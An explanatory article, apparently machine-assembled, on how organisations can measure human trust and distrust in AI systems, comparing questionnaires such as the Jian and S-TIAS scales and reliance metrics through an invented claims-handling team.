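# Measuring trust in human-AI teams: baselines before deployment, drift over time, and comparison across organisations

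## What trust in an AI system is, and what a valid measure of it must do

Trust in an AI system is a person's attitude that the system will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose. Researchers have studied trust in machines since at least the 1970s, mostly in settings such as cockpits and factories, where operators relied too heavily on some automatic systems (misuse) and refused to use others that worked (disuse). *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when a navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers, which reduced the benefit of having them.

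The definition above is Lee and See's in plainer words. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues describe it in *To Trust or Distrust AI* (2025) as the most common one in research on human trust in AI. Its conditions about uncertainty and loss matter for measurement, because a person who knows exactly what a system will do has no need to trust it, and a person with nothing at stake is hardly trusting it. In *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust* (2026), Tielman, Bailey and colleagues therefore want experiments to carry some risk for the participant, even if it is only losing points for a wrong decision.

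In an invented example, an insurer has a team of 40 claims handlers and an AI system that recommends paying or refusing each claim. A handler makes the final decision. A wrong payment costs the insurer money, a wrong refusal hurts a customer, and the handler is accountable for both. This is a human-AI team as Tielman and colleagues use the term, because at least one person and one AI agent work towards a shared goal, in different roles, with some dependence between them.

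### Trustworthiness, reliance, calibration and distrust

Trustworthiness is how far a system deserves trust for a given task. A motorist whose navigation app has been right all year still trusts it on the morning it directs traffic over a bridge that closed last week, although the app no longer deserves that trust for that route. The motorist can rely only on perceived trustworthiness, a judgement that may be wrong. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, therefore treat building a system that deserves trust and helping outsiders to judge it accurately as separate aims.

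Reliance is the act of following a system, accepting its output or delegating to it. A handler in the invented claims team may distrust the system's assessments of flood damage and still accept its recommendations because sixty files are open and the month-end deadline leaves no choice. People can also trust a system without relying on it. Lee and See describe operators who trust an automatic system and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on. Between people, too, cooperation can occur without trust. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) give the case of an employee who cooperates with a distrusted colleague because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. If the insurer required handlers to follow the system, its logs would show near-perfect reliance whether or not the handlers trusted it.

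Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's trustworthiness. Trust above what the system deserves is overtrust, and trust below it is undertrust. Someone who places very little trust in a poor translation tool is well calibrated, while a colleague with equally little trust in an excellent tool is undertrusting it. A high trust score is therefore not a good result in itself, because it may reflect overtrust.

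Lee and See add two finer properties. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes, and specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function or moment. Suppose the invented insurer's system is right on 95% of windscreen claims and 75% of injury claims, with equal numbers of each. A handler who expects 85% accuracy on every claim is right about the average but trusts the system too little on windscreen claims and too much on injury claims. Good average calibration therefore does not guarantee appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and not following it when it is wrong.

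Distrust is harder to define because researchers use the word in two ways. Lee and See use it to mean undertrust, which is trust that falls short of a system's capabilities. Tielman and colleagues, following earlier work on trust in AI, use it only when a person actively believes that the other party may not act in their interest and so refuses to be vulnerable to it. The second usage is more helpful for measurement because it separates distrust from a lack of trust. A new handler who has never seen the system work, for example, neither trusts nor distrusts it. Scharowski and colleagues stress that distrust can also be deserved. If a system performs badly, the best outcome is for the team to actively distrust it.

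### What people base their trust on

Mayer and colleagues defined trust between people at work as a willingness to be vulnerable to another person's actions, in the expectation that the person will do something that matters, whether or not one can monitor or control them. They traced this willingness to the trusting person's own propensity to trust and to three perceived qualities of the other person: ability, benevolence and integrity. Lee and See set out a parallel list for automation.

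| Mayer and colleagues, on people | Lee and See, on automation | A handler's question in the invented claims team |
|---|---|---|
| Ability: skill within a particular domain | Performance: what the system does and has done | How often is it right about storm damage? |
| Integrity: keeping to principles the trusting person accepts | Process: how the system works, and whether its method suits the situation | Does it weigh the evidence that the policy makes relevant? |
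| Benevolence: wanting to do the trusting person good, profit aside | Purpose: why the designers built it, and whether this use fits their intent | Did the insurer buy it to settle claims correctly, or to refuse more of them? |

The bottom row shows where the analogy is weakest. Mayer and colleagues limited their definition to parties that the trusting person believes have a will of their own. A claims system has, as far as anyone at the insurer can tell, no goodwill towards its users, so Lee and See looked instead at the designers' intentions. Tielman and colleagues list as an open problem whether researchers can separate trust in an AI system from trust in the people behind it, including the manager who introduced it. A handler's low score for the system on a questionnaire may therefore reflect distrust of management.

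Lee and See report, from research on trust between people, that trust tends to be robust when it has several bases and can be volatile when it has only one. A handler who knows only the system's accuracy figures has little other reason to trust it after a week of poor results.

### Disposition, situation and learning

Two handlers using the same system can trust it differently. Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 101 papers, containing 127 studies, published between January 2002 and June 2013. Their review, also titled *Trust in automation*, sorted the sources of variation in trust into three layers.

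Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. It is close to what Mayer and colleagues call propensity to trust, a stable trait that matters most before the person knows anything about the party to be trusted. Situational trust depends on circumstances, such as the difficulty of the task or the person's confidence in their own skill. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the system. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) summarises its two parts as initial learned trust, which a person brings to the first encounter, and dynamic learned trust, which forms during use. In the invented team, a handler might be wary of machines in general but have heard good reports of this one from another branch. They might also rely on it more when tired, and revise all of this after a month of seeing its mistakes.

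Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, object that the model does not clearly separate situational from learned trust, and that researchers have confused the literature by using the terms interchangeably. They prefer to divide trust into expectations, which exist before use, and calibration, which covers everything that comes from interacting with the system across successive situations. Their division is easier to apply for a team planning to measure trust before and after deployment, because the date of a measurement mostly determines which category it belongs to.

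Even careful studies can use misleading labels for the kind of trust they measure. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) use the Human-Computer Trust Scale, a nine-item questionnaire, to measure what they call propensity to trust. Their respondents watched a short video about police facial recognition or biometric payment and then rated that technology. In Hoff and Bashir's terms, the result looks closer to initial learned trust than to a general disposition. Beltrão and colleagues also propose that scores should ideally be moderate to high, since complete trust may signal overtrust. The warning is sensible, but no fixed range can show that trust is calibrated, because the right level depends on how good the system is.

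### Where researchers disagree

The 2026 roadmap by Tielman and colleagues grew out of three workshops in 2023 and 2024, where psychologists, philosophers, computer scientists and others tried to agree on a vocabulary but settled for understanding each other's definitions. Sociologists tend to treat trust as a way of making social life less complex through shared norms and institutions. Psychologists distinguish trust based on judged competence from trust based on an emotional bond. Philosophers ask about moral obligation, and computer scientists look for a variable they can model.

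Researchers disagree about whether trust is an attitude or a behaviour. Most authors distinguish the two, and Lee and See gave the main reason: what people do with a system depends on their workload, self-confidence and time pressure as well as on what they think of it. Tielman and colleagues advise against defining trust as an attitude and then measuring only behaviour, as some studies do, but they do not rule out a behavioural definition.

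Researchers also disagree about whether an AI system can itself trust anyone. Some build agents that estimate how dependable a human teammate is and act on the estimate, and call this artificial trust. Others hold that only humans trust, and prefer the terms "expectation" or "reliability". The disagreement doesn't affect the invented claims team, because the system there only gives advice.

A third disagreement affects every attempt to measure calibration. Engineers can report a system's accuracy as a number, but Tielman and colleagues note that trustworthiness also depends on context and perhaps on who is doing the trusting, and they doubt that it makes sense to compare such a number with a questionnaire score. They are right to doubt this, because a trust score of 4 out of 5 does not correspond to 80% accuracy or any other percentage. An investigator can instead check whether trust rises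 and falls with accuracy across tasks, or ask people how many recommendations in a hundred they expect to be right. The second method puts trust and accuracy on the same scale, but it captures only the performance part of trust.

### Validating a trust structure or a trust mechanism

People at work rarely trust a system in isolation. A handler in the invented team might accept windscreen recommendations at a glance, take injury claims to an experienced colleague, and rely on a supervisor to check a sample of refusals every Friday. The team's trust structure is who trusts whom or what, for which tasks, and which checks support that trust. A trust mechanism is a practice that an organisation adopts to make trust match trustworthiness. Examples include explanations, displayed confidence, second checks, training and outside assurance.

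Suppose an insurer adds a display of its AI system's confidence in each recommendation, and the claims team's average trust score then rises from 3.4 to 3.9 out of 5. To validate the display, the insurer first has to show that its questionnaire measures trust and not, for example, satisfaction with a better screen. It then has to show that trust matches the system's trustworthiness, with scores rising for the claims the system handles well and falling for those it handles badly. An equal rise for all claims would show only that handlers trust the system more. Finally, the insurer has to show that trust predicts reliance, because otherwise managers can't use the scores to predict how the team will decide claims.

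A failure at each of these steps calls for a different response. If trust does not track trustworthiness, the questionnaire may still be sound, because a good measure of trust gives a bad system high scores when people overtrust it. In that case, the fault lies in the mechanism or in what handlers have had a chance to learn. If trust does not predict reliance, the cause may be the questionnaire or the workplace, since a deadline or a compulsory-use rule can hide any effect of attitudes. Even if trust strongly predicts reliance, handlers may not be following the right advice and resisting the wrong advice. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) measure these two behaviours separately.

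### Reliability and the kinds of validity evidence

Reliability is the consistency of scores. Internal consistency is how closely the items of one questionnaire agree with each other. Researchers usually report it as Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as agreement grows. Beltrão and colleagues obtained an alpha of .81 in a sample of 711 people and .86 in another of 227. Test-retest reliability is the agreement between scores from the same people on two occasions. Lee and See cite an internal consistency of .76 and a retest reliability of .56 after seven months for an older scale of general trust in other people. A retest figure like that would be ambiguous for trust in a particular system, because the instrument may be noisy or people may have changed their minds for good reason.

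Validity is the extent to which evidence supports users' claims about what a score measures. A highly reliable scale can still measure the wrong thing.

Evidence about content shows whether a questionnaire's items cover the concept of trust and nothing else. Many trust questionnaires ask whether a system is capable or honest, which strictly speaking is about perceived trustworthiness. Scharowski and colleagues regard this as confusing related ideas, but Tielman and colleagues think it reasonable to have many such questionnaires, because what makes a system trustworthy varies with the setting. In practice, an insurer needs to know whether its items address trust or perceived trustworthiness.

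The correlations among a questionnaire's items are evidence of its factor structure, meaning how many distinct things it measures. Scharowski and colleagues found two factors, trust and distrust, in the most widely used trust scale, whose designers had intended one. Convergent evidence is a substantial correlation with other measures of the same concept. Comparisons between groups or dates also need measurement invariance, which means that people with equal trust have the same expected answers regardless of their group or when they respond.

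Criterion evidence is a relation between scores and an outcome they should predict, such as reliance or missed errors. A plausible scale can fail this test. Lee and See describe an experiment with a complacency scale, a questionnaire on people's general tendency to trust automation. When the system's reliability stayed constant, high scorers detected 53.4% of its failures and low scorers 18.7%, although one would expect high scorers to watch the system less closely and miss more. On those figures, an insurer that used the scale to identify the handlers most likely to miss the system's errors would have picked the wrong people. Lee and See suggest, only as a possibility to investigate, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do.

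## Choosing and checking a trust questionnaire

Most researchers measure trust in AI with a questionnaire. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of publications on the subject use one. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found 30 scales for aspects of trust in automation, along with many single questions. An organisation has to decide what its staff will rate, which scale to use, how much of the wording to change and how to turn answers into scores. It must then check that the scale works for its own staff.

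### What staff should rate

A handler in the hypothetical claims team could have different opinions of AI in general, the insurer's system, the system's recommendations on injury claims, and the company that sold the system. Existing scales differ in which of these they cover. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of persuasive conversations between people and language models, includes a scale about language models as a class, with an item on trusting them more than other people (the paper lists the wording). Other scales cover one named system or one piece of advice.

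The choice of questionnaire affects whether scores relate to behaviour. In *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) gave 385 people in the UK a description of a patient's symptoms. Each person chose between emergency care, an ordinary appointment and waiting, then saw advice from a language model and chose again. Among the 146 people whose first choice differed from the advice, switching to the advised option correlated at .35 with trust in that piece of advice, but only at .07 with a general propensity to trust technology. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.) On this evidence, asking the claims team how they feel about AI would do very little to predict who will follow the system.

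People asked how much they trust one thing sometimes rate another. Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, interviewed 68 students and teachers at a high school. One interviewee expressed general distrust of generative AI because developers had trained it on artists' work without permission, which is a complaint about companies. One or two separate questions about the vendor and the management let respondents record such complaints separately.

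In the same interviews, trust varied with the task. People who were relaxed about AI-written drafts or fiction were sceptical of AI-written news. If a system does several jobs of differing difficulty, a short scale repeated for each job is therefore more informative than a long scale about the whole system.

### The scale of Jian, Bisantz and Drury

The most widely used questionnaire dates from 2000, when Jian, Bisantz and Drury published 12 items on trust in automated systems. It has at least three names (the Trust between People and Automation scale, the Trust in Automation Scale and the Trust in Automated Systems Survey), so papers that seem to use different instruments may be using the same one. Its designers found two clusters of words that people link to trust in machines and drew the items from them. Respondents rate each item from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely).

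| Items | What they cover |
|---|---|
| 1–5 | Deception, underhand behaviour, suspicion, wariness, harmful outcomes |
| 6–12 | Confidence, security, integrity, dependability, reliability, trust, familiarity |

Although there were two clusters, people's ratings of trust and distrust correlated at −.95 to −.96, and Jian and colleagues concluded that the two are opposite ends of a single dimension. Analysts who accept this reverse the five distrust answers (7 becomes 1, 6 becomes 2, and so on) and average all 12. Other researchers leave the five answers as they are and average the trust and distrust answers separately.

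Some items don't suit particular workplaces. Item 5 is about whether the system's action will have a harmful outcome, and a claims handler might reasonably answer that refusing a claim always harms the claimant, even when the refusal is correct. Kopka and colleagues doubt that people can meaningfully judge whether a system giving health advice is "underhanded".

Item 12, on familiarity, can raise a team's trust score between surveys even when trust hasn't changed. If the invented team's handlers rate their familiarity with the system at 2 before deployment and 6 three months later, and change no other answer, their average on items 6–12 rises by 0.57 points and their 12-item average by 0.33. Item 12 also had the weakest correlation with the rest of the scale in McGrath and colleagues' data, at .33 to .39, while every other item reached at least .46. A team that plans to survey its staff more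 than once should calculate trust with and without item 12.

### Testing one factor against two

Factor analysis tests whether a small number of underlying attitudes could produce the correlations among a questionnaire's items. If one attitude produced all 12 answers, how strongly people agree that a system is reliable should predict how strongly they deny that it is deceptive. In a confirmatory factor analysis, researchers state in advance which items belong to which factor. Software then calculates how closely this model can reproduce the correlations in the data.

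Scharowski and colleagues ran this test on the Jian scale with 1,485 US residents. Each person watched two videos, one of a chatbot and one of an automated car. One system behaved well and the other badly. The good car drove safely through a city, while the bad one approached a crossing without seeming to slow for a pedestrian. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, while the bad one made errors such as saying that 50 is bigger than 5,000. Respondents filled in the scale after each video, which produced 2,970 responses. The researchers' only change to the items was to replace the word "system" with "AI".

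| Measure of fit | The study's criterion | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA | below .06 | .157 | .103 |
| CFI | at least .95 | .887 | .952 |
| SRMR | at most .08 | .085 | .051 |

RMSEA (root mean square error of approximation) is the model's misfit after an allowance for its complexity, so lower is better. Its basic formula is:

RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

Here χ² is the total discrepancy between the model and the data, N is the number of responses, and df (degrees of freedom) is the number of variances and covariances among the items minus the number of quantities the model estimates. Twelve items have 78 variances and covariances. The one-factor model estimates 24 quantities, leaving 54 degrees of freedom, and the two-factor model estimates one more, the correlation between trust and distrust. Scharowski and colleagues used a variant of the formula adjusted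 for the uneven distribution of their answers, so this example of the plain formula uses figures from Lai and colleagues, who tested a one-factor model of a different, ten-item scale on 479 people. Their χ² of 573.9 with 35 degrees of freedom gives √[538.9 / (35 × 478)], or .179, a very poor fit.

CFI (comparative fit index) measures how much better the model fits the data than a model in which the items are uncorrelated, and its best possible value is 1. SRMR (standardised root mean square residual) is roughly the typical gap between the correlations in the data and those the model predicts.

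The single-factor model met none of the three fit criteria. The two-factor model met two, but its RMSEA of .103 was well above the study's limit of .06, so it fits better than the single-factor model but does not describe every relation among the items well. One possible reason is that "dependable" and "reliable" are near-synonyms, so people's answers to them may agree more closely than a shared attitude alone would predict.

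Trust and distrust correlated at −.70, which is strong but well short of the −.95 reported in 2000. Part of that correlation comes from pooling people who watched good systems with people who watched bad ones, because the difference between the videos moves trust and distrust in opposite directions. The published means and standard deviations imply an average correlation of about −.46 among people who watched the same video. Those people are more like a claims team, whose members all rate one system.

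Trust and distrust scores also related differently to emotion. Positive feelings while watching correlated at .41 with trust and −.17 with distrust, and negative feelings correlated at −.32 with trust and .46 with distrust. If distrust were just the opposite of trust, the two correlations for each kind of feeling would be equal in size and opposite in sign.

Both scores differed widely between the two chatbots. Average trust was 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one, and average distrust was 2.31 and 4.81. This is reassuring about the items, but the test was easy because the bad chatbot got basic arithmetic wrong. The study cannot show whether the scale would detect a drop in a claims system's accuracy from 92% to 88%. The respondents had also only watched the systems, and had no decision of their own at stake.

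### Two handlers with the same average

Suppose two handlers in the invented claims team, Priya and Tom, fill in the scale. It has seven trust items and five distrust items, which are reverse-scored, so the 12-item average is [7 × trust + 5 × (8 − distrust)] / 12.

| | Trust (items 6–12) | Distrust (items 1–5) | 12-item average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 5.0 | 5.4 | 4.0 |
| Tom | 2.0 | 1.2 | 4.0 |

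A manager who sees only the last column will think both handlers are lukewarm about the system, and might send both to a presentation on its accuracy. Tom joined last month and has barely used the system. He has no grounds to trust or suspect it, so supervised practice with feedback would help him more than a presentation.

Priya has used the system for a year. She accepts its windscreen recommendations but has found valid injury claims that it refused. The manager should ask her which claims those were, because a fault in the system may justify her distrust. A presentation intended to raise her trust score could lead her to stop the checks that are catching these errors.

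Scharowski and colleagues describe the same pattern in a person who uses a chatbot for poems but always double-checks its scientific references. They consider high trust combined with high distrust the best state when a system is good at some tasks and bad at others.

The example has a weakness because poems and references are different tasks. If Priya rated windscreen and injury recommendations separately, she might report high trust and low distrust for one and the reverse for the other, so a single score for each would lose little information. Separate trust and distrust scores are most useful when people can only rate the system as a whole. They also distinguish Tom, who has no opinion yet, from someone with a bad opinion, which ratings by task would do only if they included distrust.

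### The case for a single score

The main objection to two factors is that they may come from the wording. In the Jian scale, every trust item is favourable to the system and every distrust item is unfavourable. Some people agree with most statements regardless of content, and others misread negative ones. Either makes the unfavourable items cluster together even if respondents have only one attitude. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this alternative explanation of their result, as do McGrath and colleagues. The scale of Kopka and colleagues divides its items the same way, so its two factors (which correlate at −.84) could also come from the wording. A better test would be to include favourably worded statements that express distrust, such as "I am right to check everything it recommends", and check whether they group with the other distrust items.

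McGrath and colleagues found two factors in their own data but still averaged all 12 items into one score. They justified this by the scale's high internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha of .94), which they took to suggest that the items measure a similar concept. They also suggested that trust and distrust might both be parts of a broader attitude.

A high alpha is weak evidence that a questionnaire measures a single thing. When items have similar variances, alpha is approximately k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r), where k is the number of items and r is their average correlation, so it rises with both. Suppose that, after reverse-scoring the distrust items, correlations are .6 within the trust items and within the distrust items, but only .2 between the two groups. The average correlation is .39, and 12 such items have an alpha of .88. Most researchers would call that good reliability, even though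 the items form two clusters.

A team that only wants to predict who will follow the system may gain little from the distrust items, which is a more practical argument for simplicity. In the study by Kopka and colleagues, the distrust score correlated at only −.19 with switching to the AI's advice, compared with .35 for the trust score.

For other purposes, the evidence favours separate scores for trust and distrust. Scharowski and colleagues advise researchers to report both and not to reverse or combine them, which requires no extra questions. An organisation should also keep the answers to individual items, because it can't recover the two scores from a stored 12-item average. It can still calculate that average from the answers to compare its results with older studies.

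### Three items in place of twelve

Twelve items take too long to answer in the middle of a task or every week. McGrath and colleagues, mainly at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, therefore built a three-item version, the Short Trust in Automation Scale (S-TIAS). Respondents rate whether they are confident in the AI assistant, find it reliable and can trust it, using the same scale of 1 to 7, and the three ratings are averaged.

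They began with two studies of the full scale, each with 270 US participants. Each participant read a short written scenario about one AI application. In one scenario, an assistant had previously recommended a phone plan. In the first study's good version, the plan suited the customer. In the bad version, it had poor reception and too little data, and the customer was stuck with it for six months. The second study varied the assistant's integrity. In its bad version, the assistant listed plans from paying providers first without saying so. Other participants read about self-driving cars, medical diagnosis or flight booking.

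Trust was 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations higher after the good versions. Researchers usually call a difference of 0.8 on this measure, Cohen's d, large. The team then picked the three items that performed best across the applications and tested them in two more studies, of 182 and 180 people. Participants read about the phone-plan assistant and answered either the short or the full version of the questionnaire.

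| What the vignette varied | Measure | Full scale | S-TIAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Difference in trust (Cohen's d) | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Performance | Variation in intentions explained | 80% | 85% |
| Integrity | Difference in trust (Cohen's d) | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Integrity | Variation in intentions explained | 76% | 88% |

The percentages measure how well each model as a whole accounted for people's stated intention to follow the assistant's recommendations. The models also included age, education, gender, general propensity to trust and the version of the vignette.

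These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because they concern what participants said they would do, not what they did. Participants answered the intention questions right after the trust questions, on another seven-point scale, about an assistant they had only read about. Someone who has just rated an assistant as trustworthy will probably say they would follow it, if only to be consistent.

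Kopka and colleagues found that scores on the full Jian scale correlated at .24 with switching to the AI's advice, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the tasks differ and correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be lower. The gap is still large enough that an insurer should not expect S-TIAS scores to predict its handlers' decisions. McGrath and colleagues themselves call for studies that use actual behaviour.

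The S-TIAS also contains no distrust item. Its three items all come from the trust side of the full scale, so their scores can be averaged, but Tom and a handler who actively suspects the system could both score 2. An organisation can address this by using the full scale at a few important dates, such as before deployment, and the S-TIAS in between.

### Scales for generative AI, language models and health advice

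Researchers have published many new scales since people began using generative AI, and these scales define trust quite differently. Lai and colleagues list eight recent instruments for trust in AI and generative AI, which together cover competence, reliability, benevolence, emotional validation and even the suspension of critical judgement, where a high score indicates overtrust.

Kopka and colleagues designed their health-advice scale to measure trust in one piece of advice rather than a judgement of the system's qualities. A language model generated 60 candidate items from definitions of trust and distrust. An automated procedure removed 32, and ratings by ten experts cut the remaining 28 to ten. A four-item version has one item about beliefs and one about feelings for both trust and distrust.

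The full scale's trust items correlated more strongly with switching to the advice (.35, uncertainty range .20 to .49) than the Jian scale did (.24, range .09 to .39), but the ranges overlap widely. Participants also answered the questionnaire after deciding whether to switch, so some may have reported trust because they had just followed the advice.

*Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents the Human-AI Trust Scale, which covers generative AI as a whole. The scale has four parts: affective trust, competence trust, benevolence and integrity, and perceived risk. Four of the five perceived-risk items are the Jian scale's distrust items with small changes in wording, so the new scale is less independent of the old one than it appears. The affective trust items include some about the AI being a close friend or part of oneself, which may suit people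 who chat with a companion app but would puzzle a claims handler.

The ten-item scale by Lai and colleagues has a different problem. Three of its items state that the respondent would trust generative AI more if it explained how it works, explained its outputs or provided sources. Someone who distrusts a system because it gives no sources will agree strongly with the item about sources, which raises their overall trust score. When the researchers entered the scale's three parts in one analysis, people who scored higher on the part made up of these items used AI less often and for fewer purposes. The items help show what respondents want from a system, but they should not count towards a measure of how much people trust it now.

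The Perceived Trustworthiness of LLMs scale, from *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness* by Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues, has eight items about the language model a person uses most, covering matters such as accuracy, privacy, fairness and compliance with the law. Its designers say it measures perceived trustworthiness rather than willingness to rely. But each item begins "I trust my primary LLM will", and *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version* (2026), a study of dependency on language models, used the eight items to measure trust. The scale's sample also excluded people who neither used a language model often nor relied on one, so it offers little evidence about the reluctant users who matter most when an employer introduces a system.

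| Scale | What people rate | Length and scores | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jian and colleagues | One named system | 12 items: trust, distrust | 1,485 people in the Basel-led study; RMSEA .103 |
| S-TIAS, by McGrath and colleagues | One named system | 3 items: trust | About 180 people across two experiments; predicts stated intentions |
| Health-advice scale, by Kopka and colleagues | One piece of advice | 10 or 4 items: trust, distrust | 385 people; RMSEA .07; correlated with following advice |
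| Human-AI Trust Scale, by Sun and colleagues | Generative AI | 22 items: four scores | 2,972 people in China and the US; RMSEA .055; correlated with reported use |
| Public-trust scale, by Lai and colleagues | Generative AI | 10 items: three scores | 934 people in China; RMSEA .071; correlated with reported use |
| Perceived-trustworthiness scale, by Yankouskaya and colleagues | The language model a person uses most | 8 items: one score | 752 people in the UK; alpha .90 |

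These papers use different standards for good fit. Scharowski and colleagues required an RMSEA below .06, Sun and colleagues allowed .07, and Kopka and colleagues allowed .08. McGrath and colleagues cited the .06 limit but described a model with an RMSEA of .09 as having adequate to good fit. Readers can compare scales better by their fit values than by the papers' descriptions of fit.

Of the six scales, the Jian scale with two scores suits the invented claims team best, with the S-TIAS for quick checks. The Jian scale concerns a single system, includes distrust, and has had more independent testing than the newer scales. The health-advice scale has better evidence on behaviour, but the insurer would have to rewrite every item.

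### What rewording and home-made scales cost

More than half of publications that use an existing trust questionnaire change its items, according to an estimate cited by Scharowski and colleagues. Few of those publications test the altered version. Even replacing "system" with "artificial intelligence" can affect the answers, because people judge the same technology differently under different names. A sensible rule for an employer is to insert the name its staff use for the system and leave everything else unchanged, including the seven response options. Translation also changes the wording, so a translated version needs its own check before anyone compares countries.

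Larger changes prevent comparison with earlier results. *The impact of AI service quality on researchers' work wellbeing* measured trust with a revised, nine-item version of a scale for generative AI in higher education. The revised version has two dimensions, while the original has six, according to the summary by Lai and colleagues. The revised version fitted reasonably well when the study checked it (CFI .96, RMSEA .08), but its scores can't be compared with scores from the original, even if each version works well in its own sample.

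Researchers who borrow a scale can still follow good practice. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) used an 11-item trust scale and first tested whether the answers formed three factors, as theory suggested, or two, as the scale's designers had found. Benevolence and integrity correlated at .966, which meant respondents hardly distinguished between them, so the study kept two factors. Its RMSEA was still high at .106, but the paper reports the figure, so readers can take it into account.

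People usually write their own trust scale because they feel no existing one fits their situation, which is a reasonable complaint. *Understanding dimensions of trust in AI through quantitative cognition* gives the lack of a universally accepted scale as its reason for assembling a questionnaire from several others. But nobody else has scores on a new scale to compare with. If the claims team wrote its own items and averaged 3.4 out of 5, the insurer could not tell whether that was high or low for a new system. It would also have no earlier evidence that the items measure trust. Questions specific to the workplace are still worth asking, as long as they come after the standard scale and are scored separately.

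### When one question is enough

With only one question, a slip or misreading directly affects the score because no other answers balance it. The analyst also cannot calculate internal consistency or separate trust from distrust. Scharowski and colleagues generally advise against single items because they often have little design or testing behind them and are less suited to complex concepts. They did use one to ask how risky each video seemed, because they only needed to confirm that the videos differed in risk and knew of no suitable scale.

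Data from McGrath and colleagues suggest that a plain question about trust works better than its reputation implies. The item "I can trust the system" correlated at .84 to .91 with the rest of the 12-item scale. The S-TIAS has an alpha of .97, which implies an average correlation of about .92 among its three items, so they are nearly redundant. McGrath and colleagues say they will report on a single-item measure in future work. Until then, there is too little evidence to assume that one question can replace a scale.

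A single item is defensible when a longer scale would interrupt the work, the organisation wants a group average rather than a judgement on one person, and the same people also answer a full scale from time to time. In the invented team, handlers could rate "I can trust the system" every Friday and complete all 12 items each quarter. If the Friday ratings fall, the quarterly distrust items can help show whether handlers have become suspicious or only less confident. One question is also enough for a narrow estimate, such as how many of the next hundred recommendations will be right.

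### Checking the scale on one's own staff

An insurer with 40 handlers has too few people to repeat the factor analysis. Scharowski and colleagues followed a guideline of 20 responses per parameter, which means 500 responses for the two-factor model of the Jian scale, with its 25 parameters. Kopka and colleagues cite a minimum of 300. A small organisation therefore has to rely on published evidence for how many factors the scale has. It can also share its data without names, as Scharowski and colleagues recommend for small samples, so that researchers can combine them with data from elsewhere.

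The insurer can still run simpler checks. The most useful is to ask five or six handlers, before the survey, to read the items aloud and say what they think each one means. If two of them think "security" refers to data protection and a third thinks it means job security, the insurer has found an ambiguity that no statistic would have revealed. It can then add a short explanation for everyone or drop the item from its score, and record which it did.

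After the survey, the analyst should look for items that many people skipped and for people who gave the same answer throughout. A handler who ticks 6 for every item has called the system both reliable and deceptive. This contradiction is visible in the separate scores of 6 and 6, but not in the 12-item average, which is an unremarkable 4.3. The handler might have been careless or might hold a strong version of Priya's mixed view. An attention check (an item that states which option to tick) can help to distinguish between the two.

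The team should calculate alpha separately for trust and distrust. The correlation between the two scores is also worth reporting, but with 40 people it is too imprecise to decide between one factor and two. For example, an observed correlation of −.70 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −.50 to −.83.

The last check is whether scores differ where they should. The invented insurer's system is much more accurate on windscreen claims than on injury claims, so experienced handlers should trust its windscreen recommendations more. For each type of claim, the insurer can ask them to complete the S-TIAS and estimate how many recommendations in a hundred are right. If the estimates differ between the two types but the trust scores do not, the insurer should doubt the scale or ask whether something other than accuracy affects the handlers' trust. If neither differs, the handlers probably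 have not noticed how much worse the system is at injury claims.

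## Measuring whether people follow AI advice when they should

A questionnaire can show what people think of a system, but not what they do when it is wrong. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered 30 reasoning questions and then revisited five of them with a language model's help. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time with some students and for a wrong answer every time with the others. In the fifth, it always argued against an answer that the student had got right, and students' confidence in these answers had averaged 95%.

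Among students who never learned the correct answers along the way, 48% adopted the assistant's wrong answer in the fifth conversation if it had always been wrong until then, compared with 38% if it had always been right. That difference could easily be chance. But the students' ratings of how deceptive the assistant was varied with its record. A manager who saw only those ratings would think people had adjusted to the bad assistant, even though they followed it about as often as the good one.

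Investigators can observe reliance directly, but choosing a formula to measure it is hard because the same decisions can look careful or careless depending on what the formula counts.

### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

Suppose the insurer in the invented example runs a trial. Each of its 40 handlers judges 50 past claims whose correct outcome the insurer knows, which produces 2,000 judgements. For each claim, the handler decides alone, sees the AI system's recommendation, and decides again.

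| First judgement and AI advice | Judgements | Final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1,200 | All stay right |
| Handler wrong, AI right | 400 | 280 switch and become right, 120 stay wrong |
| Handler right, AI wrong | 300 | 180 hold and stay right, 120 switch and become wrong |
| Both wrong | 100 | All stay wrong |

The handlers alone are right in 1,500 cases (75%) and the AI in 1,600 (80%). The final decisions are right in 1,660 (83%).

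The simplest measure is the agreement rate:

agreement rate = final decisions that match the AI's advice / all decisions

Here the handler's final answer matched the AI's in 1,700 of 2,000 cases, or 85%. This overstates reliance, because in 1,300 of those cases the handler had reached the same answer before seeing the AI's. A team that ignored the system completely would still score 65%.

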